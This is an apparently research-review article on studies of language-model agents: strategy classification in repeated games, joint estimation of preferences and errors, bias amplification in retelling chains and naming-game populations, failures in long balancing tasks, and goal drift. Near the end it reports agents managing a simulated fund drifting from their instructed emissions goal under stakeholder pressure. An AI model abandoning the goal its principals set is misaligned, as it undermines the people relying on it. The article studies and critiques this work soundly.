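| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |

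All four strategies make identical moves for the first three rounds. Always cooperate differs from the others in round 4, and tit-for-tat differs from the remaining two in round 5. Win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger differ only after the partner defects a second time. If the partner had never defected, all four would have made identical moves no matter how many rounds were played.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of matching in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. They generated artificial games using four strategies (win-stay, lose-shift; tit-for-tat; always cooperate; and always defect) and changed some moves at random to add noise. They then trained classifiers to label each sequence of moves with the strategy behind it. The best classifier, a neural network that processes the rounds in order, identified about 94% of sequences correctly when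 5% of moves were noise. The researchers applied it to ten-round games played by four language models and kept only the cases in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9.

A classifier can assign a high probability to the wrong strategy if the true one is missing from its list. Against the partner who defected once, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. Both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift would produce these moves, the latter because the partner cooperated in every later round, so each defection counted as a win. With 5% noise and no initial preference among Huynh and colleagues' four strategies, an ideal classifier would give win-stay, lose-shift a probability of about 95%. Yet GPT-4 also defected in nine of ten rounds against a partner who always defected, where win-stay, lose-shift would have defected in only five. Of the strategies discussed here, only grim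 trigger fits both records.

Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that short sequences can fit several strategies, so they used fixed rules to give each game every label that fitted it, and counted each label separately. Under such rules, a game in which both players always cooperate would count towards tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and always cooperate. If all of a model's games went this way, each of these three strategies would have a 33% share, even though nobody had seen how the model responds to a defection.

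The reported shares are therefore hard to interpret. Mistral Large's were 30% tit-for-tat, 26% always cooperate, 24% win-stay/lose-shift and 20% always defect. This spread could reflect a real mixture of strategies or many ambiguous games. The paper also contradicts itself in two places. It reports a 46.5% share of win-stay/lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B but concludes that this model often defaults to always defecting. The main text also links constant defection most strongly to Arabic prompts, while the appendix links it most strongly to English ones.

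*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a method from Willis and colleagues that avoids inferring the strategy from moves. The model writes out a complete strategy in words, and the experimenters turn it into a Python program. The program specifies a move for every possible history, including those that never occur in play. This does not show whether the model would follow its written strategy when choosing move by move, just as questionnaire answers do not show whether a model would act on them.

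### Estimating preferences and errors together

A strategy describes how a player responds but not what the player wants. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's preferences together with the errors it makes in acting on them. They use three games, each lasting one to five rounds, in which a language model plays with a scripted partner. In every round, both players receive ten tokens and choose a whole number from 0 to 10.

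In the public goods game, this number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor, but the two players together receive more than one. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold. In the common-pool game, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting from a shared stock, which regrows but collapses if it gets too low. Choices also affect an environmental score, which the prompt reports separately from the tokens.

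For each game, the researchers drew 500 random scenarios, which varied in the number of rounds, either player's head start, the players' relative returns, the environmental stakes, the partner's rule and the settings specific to the game. They ran 400 of the scenarios once and the other 100 ten times each, to see how much a model's choices vary under identical conditions.

The prompt stated the partner's rule, such as always contributing the same amount or copying the model's previous choice. Without this information, a low contribution could reflect the model's pessimistic guess about the partner rather than its preferences. GPT-4 played differently when it learned the partner's rule, which shows that such guesses can affect its choices.

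The model's preferences enter through a utility function, which scores every outcome:

U = {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE} / 10, with m + |q| + v = 1.

X is the model's total in tokens, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weight m measures how much money matters, and a, between 0 and 1, is the share of that weight given to the partner's money. The player dislikes a gap between the two totals if q is positive and likes one if q is negative. The weight v measures concern for the environment. A purely selfish player has m = 1 and a = q = v = 0.

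From these weights, the method calculates a value Q(x) for each possible choice x, assuming that the player will choose well in the remaining rounds. The probability of choosing x is then proportional to

exp(βQ(x) + b·r(x)),

where r(x) is 1 if x repeats the previous choice and 0 otherwise. The precision β does the same job as the inverse temperature in the learning model for the planet game. The number b measures a habit of repeating choices.

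Planning can fail in two ways. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of future rounds, and with probability ω the player ignores them altogether and considers only the current round. Finally, with probability ε the player lapses and picks any of the 11 numbers at random. The complete rule is

P(x) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(x) + ω p_one(x)] + ε/11,

where p_full is the probability based on all remaining rounds and p_one is the probability based on the current round alone. With ε = 0.11, for example, even a terrible choice has a probability of at least 1%.

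To fit the model, Abels and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices and search for combinations of preferences and errors that make the product large. They start from assumptions that favour careful planning and precise choice, so the estimates include errors mainly where the observed choices are hard to explain without them. The search produces a range of plausible combinations instead of a single best one.

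### How poor planning can look like a taste for unfairness

A simplified public goods game shows how assuming perfect planning can mislead an analyst. The game has two rounds, and every contributed token returns 0.8 tokens to each player. The partner contributes nothing in round 1 and copies the model's first contribution in round 2. The model starts 50 tokens ahead, but the partner's earnings count double.

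| Model's contributions | Model's total | Partner's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 10, then 0 | 76 | 52 | 24 |

A selfish player who plans ahead contributes all ten tokens in round 1, because the partner's response more than makes up for the initial loss. A selfish player who considers only the current round contributes nothing, because contributing would lose two tokens in that round. An analyst who rules out planning errors has to explain why this second player gave up six tokens and left the partner twelve worse off. Under the utility function above, the only explanation is that the player prefers a larger gap between its payoff and the partner's, which means a strongly negative q.

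Other scenarios can separate the two explanations. If the partner has the head start instead, a player with that taste for inequality should contribute everything to widen the partner's lead, while the short-sighted selfish player should still contribute nothing. One-round games also help, because they have no future rounds to overlook, so any generosity or spite in them can't come from poor planning. The researchers vary these features across 500 scenarios, which makes it much harder for one wrong explanation to fit every choice.

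### What the estimates showed

Abels and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. When not told what to value, all three had an altruism share close to zero in every game. Their inequality weights were also close to zero, indicating no preference for unfairness.

The models chose differently in a separate set of 15 tests made up of one-off choices, such as how to divide money. They weighted their partner's money about as heavily as their own and gave the environment much more weight than they did in the games. To check whether poor planning explained the difference, the researchers used the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game. The models still earned more for themselves than predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain it. For these models, one-off choices predicted behaviour in the games poorly, as questionnaires had for other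 models and tasks.

The researchers also gave the models 24 personas with specified priorities. The estimated weights correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games. Estimates of q averaged −0.99 for personas with q set to −1 and 0.98 for those with q set to 1, so the method can detect a strong taste for or against inequality.

Finer distinctions were less clear. When models were told to give money a weight of one third or one half, the average estimates were nearly the same (0.47 and 0.48). A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game but only 0.423 in the common-pool game. Either the models followed that instruction less well in the common-pool game, or that game doesn't reveal the preference as clearly.

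The joint model also predicted choices in scenarios that the researchers had left out of the fitting. It did better than a perfect planner with the instructed preferences, and better than a version that kept those preferences but estimated the errors. A version that estimated preferences but assumed almost error-free play also predicted less well, which supports including errors. But none of the reported comparisons used a model with freely estimated preferences and random imprecision alone, so the results don't show how much the separate terms for short-sightedness, discounting and habit contribute.

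Estimates from one game, without refitting, usually predicted the model's exact choices in the other games at least as well as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences did. Estimates from the collective-risk game predicted best. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something more general than a habit tied to one game, although the transferred estimates included error terms as well as preferences.

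### What remains unidentified

Choices show only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every probability unchanged. Abels and colleagues therefore fix the sum of the weights at 1. A low β could mean that the model misjudged the value of its options, or that it judged them correctly but chose inconsistently.

Even with varied scenarios, more than one combination of preferences and errors can explain the same moves. Some scenarios don't reveal differences in preferences. In the collective-risk game, for instance, a contribution that prevents the loss can protect both players, so a selfish player and an altruistic one may contribute the same amount.

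The split also depends on which motives the utility function includes. The function has no term for returning a favour or punishing a partner who has behaved badly, motives that could explain GPT-4's response to a single defection. If a model has such a motive, the method has to attribute the motive's effects to the other weights or to error.

Telling the model the partner's rule removes uncertainty about the partner only if the model believes and applies the rule. With an unknown or adaptive partner, the researchers would also have to estimate what the model expects the partner to do, and they could mistake a wrong expectation for a preference. Their games lasted at most five rounds, so the estimates don't cover preferences that might form over more rounds.

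## Chains and populations of models that influence one another

When every participant is a language model, each one's output becomes part of another's input, so a slight bias in one can carry over to the next. By contrast, a scripted partner in a game follows the same rule however the model behaves. Researchers study how biases carry over between models by passing a text along a chain of them or letting a population of them interact in pairs.

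### Retelling a text fifty times

Perez and colleagues ran a telephone-game experiment with transmission chains, in which one model's output becomes the next one's input. Every model in a chain received only the latest version of the text and an instruction that was the same at each step.

The chains started from ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments, all written by people. The researchers tested six models with each of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains per starting text, making 100 chains for each combination of model and instruction. Software scored toxicity from 0 to 1, positivity from −1 to 1, difficulty in approximate years of schooling and length in characters.

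One starting text was an angry message to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message was more polite but still about ending a friendship. When the model was instead asked to continue the text 50 times, it ended up with a tribute to a dead friend.

To estimate where the texts were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to each property:

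final value = I + s × initial value.

They then assumed that another 50 retellings would change the final text according to the same line. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating this calculation leads to I/(1 − s), the value at which a text would stop changing. They call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1 − s. For example, if I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, a text with a positivity of −0.5 ends at 0.1 and a text with 0.9 ends at 0.66. Each has moved 60% of the way to the attractor, 0.5, so the strength is 0.6.

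Attractors were stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom. They were strongest when models continued the text, weaker when models took inspiration from it and weakest when models rephrased it. The experiment's design may explain part of this difference, because the instruction to continue asks for only the new text, so the original can disappear after the first step. But when the researchers told Llama-3-8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", more freedom again produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores quickly fell to nearly zero.

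The straight line can mislead, however. A slope near zero means the end of a chain no longer depends on its start, but different chains may still end far apart. With the two Llama 3 models, positivity split into two peaks, and a single estimated end point can fall between them, where few texts finish.

### When a small shift becomes visible

Random variation can hide a small shift in a single retelling. Suppose each retelling moves a text's positivity 5% of the way towards 0.5 and adds random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05. After one retelling, texts that start at 0 have risen by only 0.025 on average, and 31% of them have become less positive. After 50 retellings, the shift has grown much more than the scatter. The average is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so only about 0.2% of the texts are below 0.

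Testing only the first output can rank two models in the wrong order. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama-3-8B's versions were much less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

As with scripted histories, a tester could find such a bias without running a chain. The tester would need to measure single responses very precisely and include the kinds of text that arise late in a chain, such as the tribute to the dead friend.

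### The naming game

In the naming game, a population must agree on a name for something without a leader or a vote. In the standard version, each agent keeps a list of words. A randomly chosen speaker says one of its words to a randomly chosen hearer. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it to its list. After enough encounters, the whole population has the same single word. If the agents have no preference, every word is equally likely to win, so the whole group locks in to a word selected by chance.

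Ashery and colleagues replaced these simple agents with language models, usually 24 copies of one model. In each random pairing, both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters, including both players' letters and the points, and gave the letters to choose from in random order. It described a game between two players and did not mention a population, so the agents had no incentive to seek agreement across the whole group.

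Populations of three of the four models still settled on one of ten letters within about 15 population rounds, and populations of as many as 200 agents also reached agreement. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models may know from their training text how such games end. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors"*, answer that this does not explain why populations settle on some letters more often than others.

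### A population bias without an individual one

Ashery and colleagues measured individual bias by recording the first letter that an agent with an empty memory chose. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A, and the populations settled on A too, so the group repeated a bias that already appeared in single answers.

None of the four models, by contrast, had a significant initial preference between Q and M (p between 0.068 and 0.849), based on 10,000 first choices from three of them and 5,000 from Llama 3. Samples of this size rule out a large preference but can miss one of about a percentage point. Yet in 40 runs per model, every model's populations favoured one letter over the other.

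Llama 3.1's responses show how such a preference can arise. After one encounter, agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. Averaged over the four possible first encounters, they chose M 48.7% of the time, still not significantly different from half. After two encounters, the average rose to 56.3%.

The difference came from mixed histories. An agent that had agreed on Q and then met a partner who played M switched to M 94% of the time, while one that had agreed on M and then met a partner who played Q switched to Q only 84% of the time. Partial agreement therefore favoured M. When the history clearly favoured one letter, agents responded to M and Q symmetrically, to within about one percentage point.

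Matching then amplifies the lean toward M. If each of two agents independently chooses M 56.3% of the time, they match on M in 31.7% of encounters and on Q in 19.1%. The ratio of M to Q is about 1.3 to 1 in choices but about 1.7 to 1 in successful matches. Agents nearly always repeat a choice that succeeded, so their next partners are more likely to encounter M, and the lean grows until the population agrees.

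Ashery and colleagues also measured how firmly a population held on to each letter once it had agreed on it. They added agents that always played the other letter and found the smallest share that converted the rest. Overturning the favoured letter took a larger share than overturning the less favoured one. The required shares ran from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, but the populations and memory lengths differed, so these figures are not fairly comparable across models. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even without the added agents.

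### Amplified, created and overturned preferences

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), the same team with one new member, then varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". Calling a model for every decision would have been too expensive, so they first recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible memory. Each encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories of zero to five encounters. They then simulated each agent's choices by drawing from these probabilities.

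In a 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues checked this shortcut on Phi-4, using all 64 memories of exactly three encounters. For each memory, they compared the recorded probability with 1,000 live answers. Four of the 64 differed at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

Individually, both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and this preference was even stronger in their populations of 24 interacting models. Neither model had an individual preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African". Both leaned towards "straight" over "gay" as individuals, but their populations more often settled on "gay".

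The reversals are the strongest evidence that a population can do more than magnify its members' initial bias. Flint and colleagues counted a model as neutral only if it was within about 0.7 percentage points of an even split. A tiny undetected preference could still explain why a population of apparently neutral models becomes biased, but it can't explain a population bias opposite to its members' initial one. As a baseline, the researchers simulated agents with a fixed preference that did not depend on memory, and those populations only amplified it.

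These results don't show whether a model is biased for or against the people these words describe, because the words appeared in a matching game with no other context and every agent earned the same points whichever word they settled on.

### The effect of group size

The table shows how often GPT-4o populations of different sizes settled on "African" rather than "White".

| Agents in the population | Runs that settled on "African" |
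|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Luck matters more in a small group. If three agents choose between two words at random, all three will pick the same word a quarter of the time, and they may then stay with it. Among 1,000 random choosers, the split will usually be within about three percentage points of even, so early luck gives neither word much of an advantage and the small asymmetries in the agents' responses decide the outcome. The same model with the same responses therefore produces mostly lock-in with three agents and a pure directional bias with 1,000.

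The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", while QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Llama 3.1's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so tests of single answers or pairs of agents would have missed it.

Flint and colleagues found the same growth with group size when agents also exchanged short justifications for their choices. They have not yet established whether reversals occur in that version.

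### Predicting the outcome from averages

For large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the individual encounters with averages, which physicists call a mean-field calculation. A simpler version shows the idea. Suppose agents remember only their latest encounter and respond as Llama 3.1 did after one encounter in the game with Q and M. An agent then chooses M with probability

- 0.990 if both players chose M,
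- 0.951 if it chose Q and its partner chose M,
- 0.005 if it chose M and its partner chose Q,
- 0.003 if both chose Q.

Let p be the share of agents that choose M in one round. In a very large population with random pairing, these four memories occur in proportions p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². The share that chooses M in the next round is therefore

p′ = 0.990p² + 0.951p(1 − p) + 0.005p(1 − p) + 0.003(1 − p)².

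Starting from p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.487, a drop of 1.3 percentage points. Feeding each result back into the formula lowers the share to about 7% after 100 rounds, and it levels off at about 6%, which is near-total agreement on Q.

Yet Ashery and colleagues' real populations, whose agents remembered five encounters, favoured M. If the measured probabilities are accurate, the same model can favour either letter, depending on how much its agents remember. Flint and colleagues report that populations with other memory lengths also amplify, create and reverse preferences, but the winning word may change with memory length.

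Their full calculation follows all 1,365 memories at once:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term subtracts agents with memory k when they have a new encounter, and the second adds agents whose encounter leaves them with that memory. The equation has no random element, so a given starting point always leads to the same outcome. The simulations agreed with the equation's predictions above the critical size for each model and word pair.

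The calculation also shows whether an agreement would last. It predicts whether a small departure would die out or grow in a population where everyone uses the same word. In the preprint's results for GPT-4o and Phi-4, the departure died out for both words in all 11 pairs. Either word could therefore survive once everyone used it, and the favoured word won because a population with empty memories starts in a state that leads to it. For Llama 3.1 with "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, and large populations never settled.

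### Starting majorities and what each agent sees

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied starting points directly, under different rules. Their agents had no memory and received no rewards. Software repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. The researchers tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions this way.

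One formula fitted almost all the responses. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent chooses the first with probability

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for example, an agent in an evenly split population chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the population holds the second opinion, the probability falls to 6%. Fitting both numbers separates conformity from preference, which is impossible using only the final result of a run.

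When the two opinions started with equal support, populations of Gemma 3 27B agents settled on gender self-identification over biological sex classification. When 90% of agents started with biological sex classification, almost every run ended with that opinion. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the populations settled on renewable energy from every starting point. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, the values fitted to Gemma implied that a majority could persist in favor of the opinion the model didn't prefer. De Marzo and colleagues call such an outcome misaligned, which here means contrary to the model's own preference and doesn't imply that either opinion is right.

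The effect of group size depends on what the agents can see. Flint and colleagues found that their populations became more predictable as they grew, but they cite earlier work in which agents that could see the whole population stopped reaching agreement above a certain size. A bias found in a population therefore depends on both the model and the rules, including the rewards, memory length and who meets whom. Different models can also produce opposite results under the same rules. All four of Flint and colleagues' models had nearly identical individual tendencies for "her" and "his", yet Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

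In all the populations described here, any agent could meet or see any other, and all the agents were copies of one model, apart from those that researchers added to overturn an agreement. The results may not carry over to networks in which agents deal mainly with a few neighbours, or to groups of different models. Perez and colleagues mixed Mistral-7B with Llama-3-8B in some chains. The end points were often, but not always, between those of chains using only one of the models, so averaging the biases of separate models does not reliably predict what they will do together.

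## Long simulations in which behaviour changes partway

A model that handles the first ten steps of a task well may handle the fiftieth badly. Several groups have tested whether sensible behaviour lasts by running models on one task for many steps, or in a simulated world for days. It often doesn't last, but a late failure doesn't prove that the model changed, because a model with the same small chance of going wrong at every step will also tend to behave well for a while and then fail.

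### Four balancing tasks

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in four text-only environments based on ideas from biology and economics. Each model completed ten independent runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history of observations, actions and rewards, and the current state, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

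- In the sustainability task, the model harvests potatoes from a stock that regrows faster the more it leaves behind.
- In the one-variable task, it eats to keep a single bodily level near a target.
- In the two-variable task, it does the same for two independent levels, A and B.
- In the harvesting task, it divides up to ten units per step between two resources, and each extra unit of a resource earns less than the one before.

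In the two-variable task, each level H changes by the rule

H ← H + a + Δ,

where a is the amount the model consumes for that level and Δ is a random change. The target is 100. The paper gives a range of −5 to 3 for Δ, but its published runs include changes from −7 to 5. Both ranges are centred on −1, so a level that gets no food should sink by about one unit per step. The model can raise a level but can't lower it. If a level is too high, the only remedy is to consume nothing for it and wait.

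Each unit consumed earns one point. If a level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points per unit of deviation at that step. If a level is 11 units too high, the model therefore loses 110 points at each step until the level falls, while the last unit consumed earned one point. The software reported the rewards and penalties for each level separately and did not add them up.

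Both models largely succeeded when they had only one level to control. Their rare failures did not escalate, so the models could understand a target and wait after overshooting it.

### The run that ended 10,978 above target

With two levels, GPT-4o mini produced the most extreme run in the paper. The table shows some of its steps.

| Step | Consumed for A, B | A relative to target | B relative to target |
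|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 8 | 0, 5 | −2 | +5 |
| 9 | 2, 0 | +1 | +10 |
| 10 | 0, 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 26 | 0, 20 | −4 | +284 |
| 31 | 0, 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0, 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0, 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6, 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

At first the model topped up levels that had fallen and consumed nothing when both were high enough. It made its first mistake at step 8, when it consumed 5 units for B although B was 3 above target. B stayed within the permitted range until step 10, when another 10 units and a random rise pushed it out. If the model had then stopped consuming for B, the level would have returned to the range in about 14 steps on average. Instead it kept consuming for B, and from step 31 its portions mostly grew by five units at a time. At step 99, the portion added 325 points to the score, while B's excess subtracted 109,840.

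The model controlled A well throughout, so it had not simply lost the ability to do the task. The paper prints 22 steps from step 8 onwards, along with A's level just before each choice. In all 22, the model fed A if A was below target and B otherwise, so there was no step in which it fed neither. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that models have difficulty waiting when they have two levels to manage, and this run closely fits that explanation.

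In two other GPT-4o mini runs, they place the start of the failure much later. One run was acceptable until step 42, when the model began to overfeed B, which ended 227 above target. They date the failure in the other run to step 67, but B was already 48 above target at step 62. The model had stopped feeding B by then, and B had fallen to 31 above target when feeding resumed. Something had probably gone wrong before step 62, since random changes alone would rarely take B to 48 above target. The recorded time of a failure can therefore depend on what the annotator counts as its start.

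### Different failures in the other tasks

The harvesting task has no upper target, but it rewards balance. If a resource's total rises from T to T′, the model earns log₁.₀₁(T′) − log₁.₀₁(T) points, and it loses points when the two totals are far apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with totals of 110 for A and 120 for B, so it was right to favour A at first. By step 7 the totals were 149 and 151, but the model continued to shift towards A, and from step 11 it gave A all ten units at every step. At step 100, those ten units earned 0.9 points. They would have earned 6.3 if the model had given them to B, and the penalty for imbalance was 460 points a step.

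Adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the models that balancing was beneficial improved performance but did not prevent all such failures. With this hint, GPT-4o mini still went from an even split to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on. By step 6 it was giving everything to B, and it continued to do so for the rest of the run.

In the sustainability task, GPT-4o mini had a milder failure in the opposite direction: it harvested too little. It took 2, 3 and 4 units in a repeating cycle while the stock stood at its maximum of 20. The stock regrows to (stock − harvest + 1)¹·¹, up to that maximum. Harvesting 5 units from a full stock gives 16¹·¹, or about 21, so the model could have taken 5 at every step and the stock would have returned to 20 each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much.

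The paper doesn't show how common any of these failures were. Pihlakas and Kuriakose went through the logs by hand, labelled the patterns they saw and published selected extracts. They released the raw data but report no aggregate scores, and they note that some runs went well to the end. Some of the short repetitive sequences could be due to chance, since anyone who searches hundreds of numbers for patterns will find a few, but chance can't explain a level almost 11,000 above target. Both models are small, low-cost ones from 2024, so the results may not apply to current systems.

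### Explanations and a way to separate them

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four hypotheses for the change in behaviour. The model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the state. It may default to maximising when it is uncertain. It may fail to consider several objectives at once, perhaps because training added different rewards together in a way that made pursuing only one good enough. Or a long, repetitive context may shift the model's internal state.

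Copying is the explanation that best fits the published runs. Portions that grow by fives, splits that move one unit at a time and a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 all look like number sequences that a text predictor would continue. The small Gemma model behaved similarly when it pressed whichever button appeared most often in its history. But copying doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini overfed B at step 8, before there was any such sequence to continue.

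Maximising is a weaker explanation. Food was unlimited, so a model trying to maximise it could have asked for a million units at once, and GPT-4o mini took too few potatoes in a task where taking more would have increased its reward. The explanation based on adding up rewards is also incomplete. In the runaway run, the penalty was hundreds of times larger than the reward, so a model that added up the points would have stopped feeding B, and this one must have given the penalty hardly any weight.

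Restarting a run from the middle with the history removed would test these explanations more directly. At step 30 of the runaway run, A was 4 above target and B was 301 above. An experimenter could give the model those two levels in a new conversation, with the same rules and the latest rewards but no earlier steps. The test would be fair because Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the tasks so that a model can play well without the history. It would also help to run one version with unrelated text as long as the missing history, and another with B as the only level. The table shows the results expected under each explanation alone.

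| Explanation | Full history | No history | Unrelated text instead | No history, B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying its own actions | Feeds B | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Maximising by default | Feeds B | Feeds B | Feeds B | Feeds B |
| Dropping one of two objectives | Feeds B | Feeds B | Feeds B | Waits |
| Effect of a long context | Feeds B | Waits | Feeds B | Waits |

The experimenter would need to repeat each version many times from several starting states. The result could also be mixed. For example, a model could make its first mistake because it lost track of one objective, then repeat the mistake because it was in the history.

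### When a late failure is evidence of drift

Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that failures often followed a period of good behaviour, and conclude that short tests may miss them. That conclusion holds even if the model never changes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at every step. It gets through 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 63% of runs fail, but only 10% fail within the first ten steps. Half of the failing runs fail after about step 38, so an observer who read the logs would see many runs in which the model behaved well and then failed.

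Simulations show drift only if the failure rate rises during the run. The failure rate for a given period is the number of runs that first fail in that period, divided by the number that had not yet failed when it began. The next table compares two hypothetical sets of 100 runs.

| Steps | First failures, constant 1% per step | Share of sound runs that fail | First failures, rising rate | Share of sound runs that fail |
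|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 22 | 22% | 16 | 16% |
| 26–50 | 17 | 22% | 16 | 19% |
| 51–75 | 13 | 22% | 16 | 24% |
| 76–100 | 10 | 22% | 16 | 31% |

If the failure rate is constant, the number of new failures falls over time because fewer runs remain that haven't failed. An equal number of new failures in each quarter of the run would mean that the rate had nearly doubled. *BioBlue* shows failures that began anywhere from the first ten steps to step 67, but these were selected as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Even a full count of failures across ten runs would leave a wide margin of error.

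Pooling different models can also hide a rise in the failure rate. If one model fails at a constant 2% per step and another at 0.1%, and both have the same number of runs, the combined rate starts at about 1%. By step 100 it has fallen to about 0.3%, because most of the remaining runs belong to the more reliable model. Analysts should therefore calculate the rate for each model and task separately.

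A rising rate would not be enough to identify the cause. The random changes might move the levels into a more difficult range as the run goes on, in which case a fresh model put in the same position would do just as badly. Restarting from that position without the history would show whether this is the case.

The constant-rate calculation also covers only the first failure. In the runaway run, dozens more mistakes followed the first, which would almost never happen if mistakes were independent and had a 1% chance of occurring at each step. Even if the first mistake was bad luck that could have come at any time, the model behaved differently after it. The changed history or levels must have made further mistakes more likely.

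### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured "goal drift", an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions. Unlike the balancing tasks, their simulation included attempts to draw the model away from its goal. The model managed a share portfolio at a fictional firm called Apex Capital, with instructions that set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. It then received news articles and stakeholder emails containing arguments for a competing goal, such as higher profits, but no direct orders to change its goal.

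The score compares each test run with a baseline run of the same model without this pressure. If the model puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. The maximum score is 1. Comparing the model with itself is a strength of the design because it removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. But Arike and colleagues counted negative differences as zero before averaging over 20 random seeds, so noise alone produces a score slightly above zero. If the percentage of the budget put into such shares varied with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in both runs, a model that never drifted would still average about 0.03.

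The scores were much larger than that. After 30 steps with a prompt that simply stated the goal of maximising profit, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions, they scored 0.25 to 0.37. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt told the model that the stated goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a loose instruction, since a real fund manager would not ignore every complaint from stakeholders.

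In a second experiment, the model first had to pursue a temporary goal, profit, for up to 64 steps, then recognise that it had reached a set condition and return to cutting emissions. The models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but after the longest phase it sometimes failed to sell those it already held. In every model, failing to sell the wrong shares was a more common error than buying them.

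Arike and colleagues then ran controls similar to those that would help with *BioBlue*. To test the effect of length alone, they replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply in almost every case, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced all the model's replies with meaningless sentences. Drift scores rose with the number of such replies. They took this as evidence that models copy the pattern in their context, but most of the correlations they relied on were not statistically significant. A model that copies nonsense also can't trade, so it gets a high drift score even if its goal hasn't changed.

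### Newer models and inherited histories

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used strong wording and measured the proportion of the portfolio in the wrong shares at each step, so a model could recover fully from a mistake. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini kept this proportion at or very near zero. The drift found by Arike and colleagues had largely disappeared on this task.

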